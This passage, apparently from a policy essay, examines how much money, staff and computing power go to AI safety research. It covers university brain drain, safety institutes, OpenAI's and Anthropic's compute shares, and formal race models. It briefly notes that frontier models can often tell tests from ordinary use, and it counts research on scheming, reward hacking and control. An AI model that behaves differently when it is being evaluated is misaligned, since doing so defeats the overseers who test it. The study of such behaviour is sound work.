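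### Researchers who leave for industry

The standard figures on industry's growing role in AI research come from a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who repeated many of them in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* for Brookings. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Their hiring of AI professors from American computer science departments had grown eightfold since 2006. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the research confirmed the worry that academics "would get priced out".

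Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US Census data on employers and earnings. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the results, the top 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million by the end of the period, in 2015 dollars. The top 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap between the two groups grew from about $0.3 million a year to about $1.5 million. Average academic salaries fell after inflation.

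The AI researchers who leave for industry are often the ones universities most want to keep. Jurowetzki and colleagues traced researchers' careers through 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. Researchers were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's frontier systems, or if their work had more impact. A 2025 follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, also found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

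Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers. It found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. This figure compares two extremes and doesn't show how many people leave. For example, if an average veteran had a 0.05% chance of moving, the highly cited early-career researcher's chance would be 5%.

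Researchers who leave universities for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved permanently to industry with similar people who changed jobs within academia. Those who went to industry saw their earnings rise by 63% relative to the others. On average, they wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out 530% more patents, though patenting started from a low base and their chance of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of papers published each year by about 1,000 in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

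When safety researchers leave universities for companies, the move could help or hurt work on the control problem. A safety researcher who joins a frontier developer gains access to its models and enough chips to run serious experiments, and may influence what the company releases. But she stops training doctoral students, and outsiders can no longer count on being able to read her findings. These figures don't separate safety researchers from other researchers, so they cannot show whether universities have lost more safety researchers than companies have gained.

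Universities used to limit the loss of professors to industry by letting them work part-time for a company. Professors interviewed in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether this still happens as often. Those who stay may also have commercial ties. From about 2017, AI academics earned a growing share of their income from second jobs, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

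### Which safety questions companies leave to universities

Chesterman and Loy, scholars at the National University of Singapore, argue that the move to industry has changed safety research. Companies tend to study models before release, through alignment and testing, and give less support to work on problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias. Chesterman and Loy base this on the study by Strauss and colleagues, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

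Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as hospitals, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. They found 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. Another category combined harmful influences on behaviour, such as flattery and addiction, with reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward. It had 6 company papers and 16 university papers. A keyword search misses papers that use other words.

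They suggest that companies have little reason to publish evidence that plaintiffs could use against them. Companies also hold the records of how people use their systems, which outsiders need for this kind of research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) similarly argues that the technology industry, which regulators may want to restrain, controls the data and pays for much of the research.

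This gives more support to critics who care most about present harms than to those who fear loss of control, because companies do a lot of alignment research and pre-release testing, the parts of safety research closest to the control problem. Strauss and colleagues blame part of the imbalance on the influence of people worried about existential risk. But leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so researchers who want to know whether a system stays under control also need to see how it behaves in ordinary use. A university cannot easily collect that evidence without a company's permission.

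### A college, a contract and a centre

Three American programmes show what universities can gain from AI work. In 2025 the University of South Florida opened a college of AI, cybersecurity and computing, after the technology entrepreneur Arnie Bellini and his wife Lauren gave the university $40 million. A new college brings a university a donor, new posts and a name that attracts applicants. It may also teach and study safety, and cybersecurity overlaps with the work of limiting what an AI agent can do. But it can succeed on enrolment and graduates' jobs without working on the control problem.

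In February 2025 the California State University system announced that it would provide OpenAI's ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. It agreed to pay about $17 million for the first 18 months. The university hoped to give poorer students the same tools as richer ones and to prepare them for work. OpenAI gained a large group of young users. As a customer, the university adds to demand for frontier AI, just as a government department does when it buys a licence. It could ask for better evidence of reliability, and would have much more leverage than a single campus.

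The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 to work on the control problem, with about $5.6 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of the center's main ideas is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it. If a person tries to switch it off, the machine can treat that as evidence that it may have misunderstood its goal. A machine that was sure of its goal would have no reason to allow this, because being switched off could only stop it from achieving that goal.

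The Berkeley centre shows that a leading university will house work on control and give it academic standing if someone funds it. It also suggests that much depended on a single donor in the field's early years. Governments have since begun to offer money too, including grants for university-led research under DARPA's AI Forge.

### Making researchers state the risks

American universities have boards that review research on people. Under federal rules, these boards should protect the participants but not consider the long-range effects of applying what the research finds. A team that trains a powerful model on public data may not need a board's approval at all.

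In 2020 Stanford began to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review, at first for one of its large AI grant programmes. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and say what they would do about them. A panel of professors from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes or a discussion. The programme released the money only after the researchers had completed the review.

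The Stanford team, led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, published an evaluation of the review's first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the second figure was wide, from 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to include more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

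This is a good result for a requirement that researchers might have resented. But the evaluation relied on researchers' own reports, had no comparison group, and could not show whether any project did less harm. The review also changes incentives only a little, because researchers have to consider risks to get the money but don't win it by making their projects safer. It covers only research that needs the grant, so a professor with company funding could go ahead without the review.

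In 2020 NeurIPS tried a lighter requirement on a much larger scale, asking for a statement in every paper of the work's broader impact, good and bad. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could write that this did not apply to them, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. A year later the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist that includes a question about possible negative effects on society.

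Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and analysed how much authors had engaged with the task and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. They concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance, and open discussion of what authors write. Authors had little to gain from a thorough statement, because a few general sentences satisfied the rule and a frank account of how a method might go wrong could give reviewers a reason to dislike the paper.

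### Whether universities still matter for the pace of AI

The most obvious objection to focusing on universities is that they no longer build frontier AI. Chesterman and Loy report that 90% of notable models in 2024 came from industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson had earlier found that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. If every university stopped capability research now, the next frontier models would probably still appear roughly on schedule.

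Universities also influence AI through the people they train, whom a count of models leaves out. Companies hire most new AI PhDs, who have spent about five years learning which questions get a paper accepted and which ones their supervisors think are worth asking. If a department rewarded work on control, it would send companies more people able to do it, though only after several years. That would matter a lot if a shortage of trained people is holding back safety research, but much less if companies would not hire them.

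Universities also lend AI companies credibility. Governments ask professors for advice because they expect them to be independent, and people trust a company's safety claims more when an academic has checked them. Chesterman and Loy note that universities found it disorienting when two Google DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with a professor. As companies gain their own prestige, they may need less from universities, but they cannot scrutinize themselves independently.

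People who want universities to provide that scrutiny usually ask for public computing power. Brookings puts the cost of one American plan, the National AI Research Resource, at $2.6 billion over six years. That is less than one month of Anthropic's computing bill from SpaceXAI at full capacity. It would still pay for many tests and experiments, but without other changes, some professors would use the computing power to compete for higher benchmark scores.

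Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to match companies at the frontier and concentrate on judging research and keeping knowledge trustworthy. They want hiring and promotion to depend on robustness, replication and the substance of a contribution instead of the number of papers. This would suit control research, much of which involves checking whether safeguards work. One department would struggle to make this change alone, because its young researchers would have fewer papers while every other department and company still counted them.

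## Counting the money and papers devoted to control

Hiring committees and companies both judge young AI researchers by their papers at the big conferences, and since 2023 a growing share of those papers has been about safety. This is some evidence against critics' claim that work on control is small and falling behind. But donors, governments and AI companies also put money, staff and computing power into safety research, and the amount of work looks different depending on which measure is used.

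### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, collected all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The team used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The AI safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

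| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The three conferences have had similar safety shares, so adding NeurIPS should not change the 2026 figure much.

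Safety research is growing faster than other research at the conferences, but from a much smaller base. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose more than sevenfold, while the number of other papers rose by about 77%. The conferences accepted 643 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2023, and nearly 5,000 more papers on other topics. A critic can therefore say that the gap is widening in absolute terms, though some of the other papers are about reliability or fairness and do nothing to make AI more powerful.

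Critics often cite an older, lower figure from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, which estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research. It counted a much wider range of publications, mostly from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so its 2% and the 8.3% cannot be read as a trend. In the conference count, the figure for 2022 was 1.0%. Strauss and colleagues found 12% to 16%, but they looked only at generative AI papers from eleven institutions and used a different definition. Safety was probably 1% or 2% of AI research before ChatGPT, and at the top conferences it is now several times that.

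The conference count could be wrong because a language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts alone. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the roughly 53,000 other papers, it would add more than 500 false safety papers, almost a quarter of the safety total. But the model flagged only 0.3% of the 2019 papers, so its false-alarm rate for that year cannot have been higher than 0.3%. The rate could be higher for recent papers if they use words such as "alignment" more freely. The team published its instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so others can check the classifications.

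The count also misses workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It is therefore a better measure of how far mainstream AI research has taken up safety than of how much safety research exists.

### Many papers on interpretability, few on scheming

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, more than a quarter of the total. Another 457 are about alignment training. Attacks and defences account for 783, of which 298 are on robustness against deliberate attack, 286 on red-teaming (in which researchers try to make a model misbehave) and 199 on safeguards. A further 164 are on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

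Only 34 papers in eight years are about scheming and deception, in which a model hides its actions or aims. Nine are about "control" in a narrow technical sense, meaning ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Five are about "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. Together, these 48 papers are fewer than one in a thousand of all those accepted.

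Those 48 papers leave out some research on the control problem. Scalable oversight clearly belongs to it, and interpretability might one day reveal that a model is scheming. New topics also tend to appear in preprints before they reach conferences. Still, the distribution is consistent with how universities reward research. A researcher can test a new attack or safeguard on today's models and report a score, but to study scheming she first has to find or build a model that schemes.

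Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these organisations or their funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the team could retrieve had such a link. Hundreds of ordinary AI researchers have evidently moved into safety without a safety charity paying them. This is evidence against the idea that academic careers leave no room for the subject, though these researchers may have chosen the parts of it that most resemble the rest of machine learning.

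### What donors give

Charitable donors paid for much of the early work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), regularly updated by Manifund, a small grant-making platform, lists thirteen funders. Their figures for 2025 total about $566 million, and their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
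| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the Berkeley centre and supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, so the field still depends heavily on one couple's decisions.

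The total for 2026 is much less certain than the one for 2025. By the autumn, Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026. Coefficient had also announced three large grants missing from the database, worth at least $240 million together, one of them spread over two years. That makes roughly $527 million, a little over half of the $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials it has since taken down. The entries also overlap because some funders give to each other. Coefficient, for example, gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million.

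Not all of this money is for the control problem, either. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes defences against biological and computer attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, said in November that donors on one of the listed platforms had agreed to give it $275,000. That is more than the Corrigibility Research Fund had awarded in grants and prizes by the end of September, which was about $207,000. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and it is central to the control problem. Other donors also pay for research on it, but much less money goes to control than to "AI safety" as a whole.

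The expected growth is still large. Manifund's grant database, Trace, records $3.5 billion in AI safety funding since 2007, and the 2026 forecast alone is more than half of that. Some of the increase comes from the AI boom, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and can give more when the company becomes more valuable. Once the foundation has published its grants, defenders of speed can fairly say that fast progress helped pay for safety research in this case.

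### Two ratios that answer different questions

Critics like to compare spending on safety with spending on AI as a whole. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had capital expenditure of about $410 billion. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which for these companies now means mostly data centres and chips. The $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research that year gives a very different picture:

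$$\frac{\$410\text{ billion}}{\$0.566\text{ billion}} \approx 720 \qquad\qquad \frac{\$3.3\text{ billion}}{\$0.566\text{ billion}} \approx 6$$

The listed donors gave about $1 for every $700 that four companies spent on equipment and buildings, but $1 for every $6 that the US government spent on civilian AI research.

The ratio of 1 to 700 compares what donors give to make AI safe with spending on building it. It is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks society cannot afford more safety research, since a 1% cut in the four companies' capital expenditure would have paid for the donors' giving seven times over. But it is a poor measure of how research effort is divided, because most of the companies' data centres serve customers, and some have nothing to do with frontier AI.

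The ratio of 1 to 6 is a fairer comparison, because both sums pay mostly for research and researchers. It suggests that safety is a substantial minority interest outside the companies. But it overstates safety's share for two reasons. The donors fund people around the world and also pay for training courses, events and policy work, while the $3.3 billion comes from one government. Neither sum includes spending by companies, which do most of the capability research.

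Judging whether safety is falling behind requires comparing the ratio of safety funding to capital expenditure from year to year. After first-quarter results in 2026, the four companies planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion, an increase of 77%. To keep pace, the donors would have to give about $1 billion. If they give the full $1.85 billion, the ratio improves to roughly 1 to 390, but if they give half of that, it worsens to about 1 to 780. Whether safety keeps up therefore depends mainly on whether Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation spend what they say they will.

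### Safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Governments pay for a different kind of safety work, the testing of advanced models. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, chaired by Hogarth, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Both institutes were to test models, often before release, and develop better tests. Neither had legal power to demand access, so companies could refuse.

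The American AI safety institute never had much money. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) put its funding at no more than $10 million for the 2024 and 2025 budget years, the least announced by any government it compared, including Canada and Singapore. The group was lobbying for more safety regulation, but later reporting supports its figure. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gave the budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million a year.

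Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The American institute's annual budget of $10 million would cover about five hours of that spending. Testing a model costs far less than training it, so a testing body does not need to match a developer's spending. But it must compete with developers for staff, and it is hard to see how it could do that on $10 million a year.

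Both governments changed their institutes' names and some of their purposes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change was a bigger loss for people who worry mainly about present harms than for those who worry about loss of control, because the institute still funds alignment research. It runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose contributors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Their support gives researchers more money, but it also makes the institute a partner of companies whose models it tests.

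In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

The unit also lost much of its independence that year. In April the White House asked the unit's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after his appointment. In June officials told the unit to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A second director lasted a few months. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials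 would move to the White House and answer to its science adviser and cyber director. The unit still had no permanent head when two former officials later told AP, anonymously, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

It is unclear whether the government did this to remove an obstacle to speed. David Sacks, while he was still a White House adviser, had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. But the officials who halted publication wanted security agencies to have more say over powerful models, which could just as well cause more delay. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support. A developer that wants to release models quickly may prefer a small civilian tester it knows to an unfamiliar intelligence agency.

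Some people told AP that moving closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and a larger budget. Even if it does, outsiders no longer have its published assessments, so outside researchers cannot check its methods or build on its results, and a company's customers cannot learn what the unit found.

### What became of OpenAI's 20%

Experiments on frontier models need so much computing power that how a company allocates its chips can matter more to safety research than a donation. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

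OpenAI's promise did not cover chips it would acquire later, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its stock every year, it would have 1,500 units to use over four years. If the team received 20 units every year, it would get 80, or about 5% of the total. If the 20 units were meant to last all four years, it would get 1.3%.

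OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of forming it, after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Former employees who left unhappy are not neutral, but Leike had no obvious reason to invent a shortage. OpenAI had not published a schedule that anyone could use to check the pledge.

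This is one of the clearer examples supporting the claim that rewarding speed leads companies to neglect safety. The company had already identified the people and the research problem and decided how much to devote to it. Demand for ChatGPT was growing very quickly, and chips were scarce. But the company was also in a bitter dispute over its leadership. Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, which may have reduced support for his team.

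### What Anthropic discloses about its computing power

Anthropic has disclosed more. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research that AI systems did themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work.

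The measurements cover only one week, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* dates to 13–20 July. A single large training run in that week could have lowered the safety share considerably. Anthropic also chose the week, the definitions and when to publish. It plans to repeat the measurements and let outside evaluators monitor them, which would make them much more useful.

Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, Anthropic acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. thezvi thought the final prospectus played down how much the company was willing to give up for safety.

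A rough estimate is still possible. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculated from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of its spending on computing. The rest went to research and other uses, such as free users and its own staff. If research took between half and three quarters of the $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, and 6% of that research computing was for safety, Anthropic spent about $270 million to $400 million on computing for safety research in those six months. Over a full year, this would be about as much as all thirteen donors gave in 2025, and salaries would be extra.

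So the ratio of 1 to 700 leaves out a large amount of safety research inside companies. The same estimate implies that Anthropic used around sixteen times as much computing power for other AI research as for safety. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, so the share it devotes to safety is probably a poor guide to the share at other developers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. It does not say that safety's share would rise, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for using the time gained on safety research. If safety's share would rise, its present level of 6% at Anthropic partly reflects what the company's rivals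 are doing, as critics of the race have long suspected.

### How much would be enough

These shares can be judged too small or too large only against a standard. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its research computing more than fivefold to reach a third.

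The researchers chose one third because they judged that safety deserves an effort comparable to capability. They did not calculate it from an estimate of the risk. The share also covers ethical use, so a company could reach it by working on bias or privacy without spending more on control. A budget is a better basis for such a rule than computing power alone, because a team that studies theory or interviews users needs many people and few chips. A company could therefore spend 20% of its research salaries on safety but use only 6% of its computing power for it.

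Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, approached the question from the size of the danger in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from what Americans already pay to avoid dying. If people will typically pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, economists say that they value a statistical life at $10 million, which is close to the figure that US agencies use. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth

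$$0.01 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$100{,}000$$

per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or somewhat over 5% of output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the face of a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

The amount people would pay to remove a risk is only an upper limit on what they should spend, since the money may not remove it. Jones therefore built a model in which the best level of spending depends on how well the spending works. For many of the values he tried, the best level was at least 1% of output a year, even if people today cared nothing about future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion, more than 160 times what the listed donors expected to give in 2026. Gan points out that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on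 AI chips should fund safety research, which would be one way to make developers bear some of the cost they impose on others.

This argument largely holds even for people who think the danger is small. Someone who puts the risk at only 1 in 10,000 should still, by the same arithmetic, be willing to pay $1,000 to remove it, or $50 a year for twenty years. For 340 million Americans, that is $17 billion a year. The argument is much more vulnerable to doubts about whether the research would help. An extra $10 billion would cost about $30 per American and would have to lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 340,000 to be worth it. That is a small reduction, but nobody knows how to measure whether a research programme has achieved it. If present methods cannot work on very capable systems, the right amount to spend on them is close to zero.

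### Whether people are scarcer than money

Some defenders of the present balance say the field could not use much more money because too few people can do the work. Donors' records contain evidence for and against this. In one small funding round that Manifund hosted in 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 received money. The corrigibility fund supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Small funders like these receive more promising applications than they fund.

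Large donors seem to have the opposite problem. In September Coefficient called for founders to start new safety organisations and offered from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so it probably has more money than suitable organisations to fund. BlueDot now pays up to $200,000 to people who want to change careers and work on AI safety or biosecurity. Such grants may help, but newcomers need years before they can lead a research group. A sudden tenfold increase in funding would therefore produce much less than ten times as much good research, at least at first.

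The shortage also comes partly from the rewards for speed. A charity, or a government institute with $10 million, cannot hire many people at the salaries companies pay leading AI researchers. If companies moved even a tenth of their capability researchers to safety, the field would grow a great deal, and nobody would have to be trained from scratch. Such moves seem possible, since most of the new safety research in the conference papers comes from people outside the specialist organisations.

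### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Another objection is that some of the work these counts include would have happened anyway. Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score that combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they checked how closely the models' safety benchmark results followed that score.

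Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. More capable models did better on a well-known test of truthfulness, for example, whether or not anyone had worked on making them truthful. A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". On other tests, capability did not help or made things worse. More capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon, and they were not reliably better at resisting prompts designed to get round their safeguards. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve by itself.

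Work on a benchmark may still be useful even if scores on it correlate with capability across existing models, since capable models may score well only because somebody did that work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method of alignment training, shows how hard it is to separate safety work from capabilities work. Researchers concerned about safety did much to develop it, but it also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which brought in the investors and governments that now want faster progress.

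The two main counts differ in how they treat research that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic classes it as capability research when it serves both equally, which lowers Anthropic's safety share. The conference count has no such rule and includes 457 papers on alignment training as safety research. Without them, safety's share of accepted papers since 2019 would fall from 4.2% to 3.4%. Excluding all of them would be too strict, because some of them study problems that do not go away as models improve, but nobody has yet checked how many do.

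## Formal models of a race between developers

Mathematical models of a race between developers offer one explanation for why people don't do more safety work. In these models, rivals choose between speed and safety, and the first to finish gains the most. In several of them, competition can lead rivals to neglect safety even if they all fear a disaster and none of them miscalculates. But small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result.

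### A lead as room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest and simplest models of an AI race, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

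Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity, or how much it dislikes the other team's victory. A team with $e=0$ does not care who wins, while a team with $e=1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-D$. It compares two expected payoffs:

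$$\text{overtake: } s-D \qquad\qquad \text{stay behind: } s(1-e)$$

The runner-up stays behind as long as $s(1-e) \ge s-D$, which simplifies to $s \le D/e$. The leader's payoff is $s$, so it chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is $s = D/e$, or complete safety if $D/e$ is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula with a short verbal argument.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. The runner-up gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader could trust the runner-up not to overtake, it would choose complete safety, which would raise its own payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the leader couldn't rely on a promise not to overtake, because the runner-up could then get almost 0.8 by breaking it.

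The model has no government, but it is easy to add one that changes the lead with a subsidy:

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A subsidy to the runner-up halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A subsidy to the leader doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Enmity falls by half | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
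| A rival's success is as bad as disaster | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely when a government helps a lagging team catch up and less likely when it helps the leader pull further ahead. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead gives a country room for safety work. But if another government responds with an equal subsidy to the runner-up, the lead returns to 0.2 and the risk is no lower than before. Halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

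They also found that more information can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33% risk of disaster, and if each knows both, the risk is 42%. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions it would otherwise have kept.

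In this model, two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions. Real developers that compete closely still spend something on safety, so the model probably exaggerates how fast safety disappears as a lead shrinks. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that its only benefit is a lower risk of disaster, but customers, courts and employees reward some precautions in other ways. Experiments with volunteers can partly test whether people reason like these teams.

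### More rivals and bigger budgets

More competitors usually make this race more dangerous. If capability ranges from 0 to 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result by modelling companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster.

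Once the market exceeds a critical size, companies in the model race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article from her university: "Because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A company that stays out would still suffer if the others caused a disaster.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Two companies are already racing, and together they create a 50% chance of a disaster that would cost every company $100 billion, including those that stayed out. If there is no disaster, the winner gains $100 billion. A third company would raise the chance of disaster to 52% and would have a one-in-three chance of finishing first. Its expected results are:

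$$\text{stay out: } -0.50 \times \$100\text{ billion} = -\$50\text{ billion}$$

$$\text{join: } \left(0.48 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.52\right) \times \$100\text{ billion} = -\$36\text{ billion}$$

The company joins because it expects to lose less that way. Even if it were certain to finish first, it would expect to lose $4 billion. All three companies would be better off if none of them raced.

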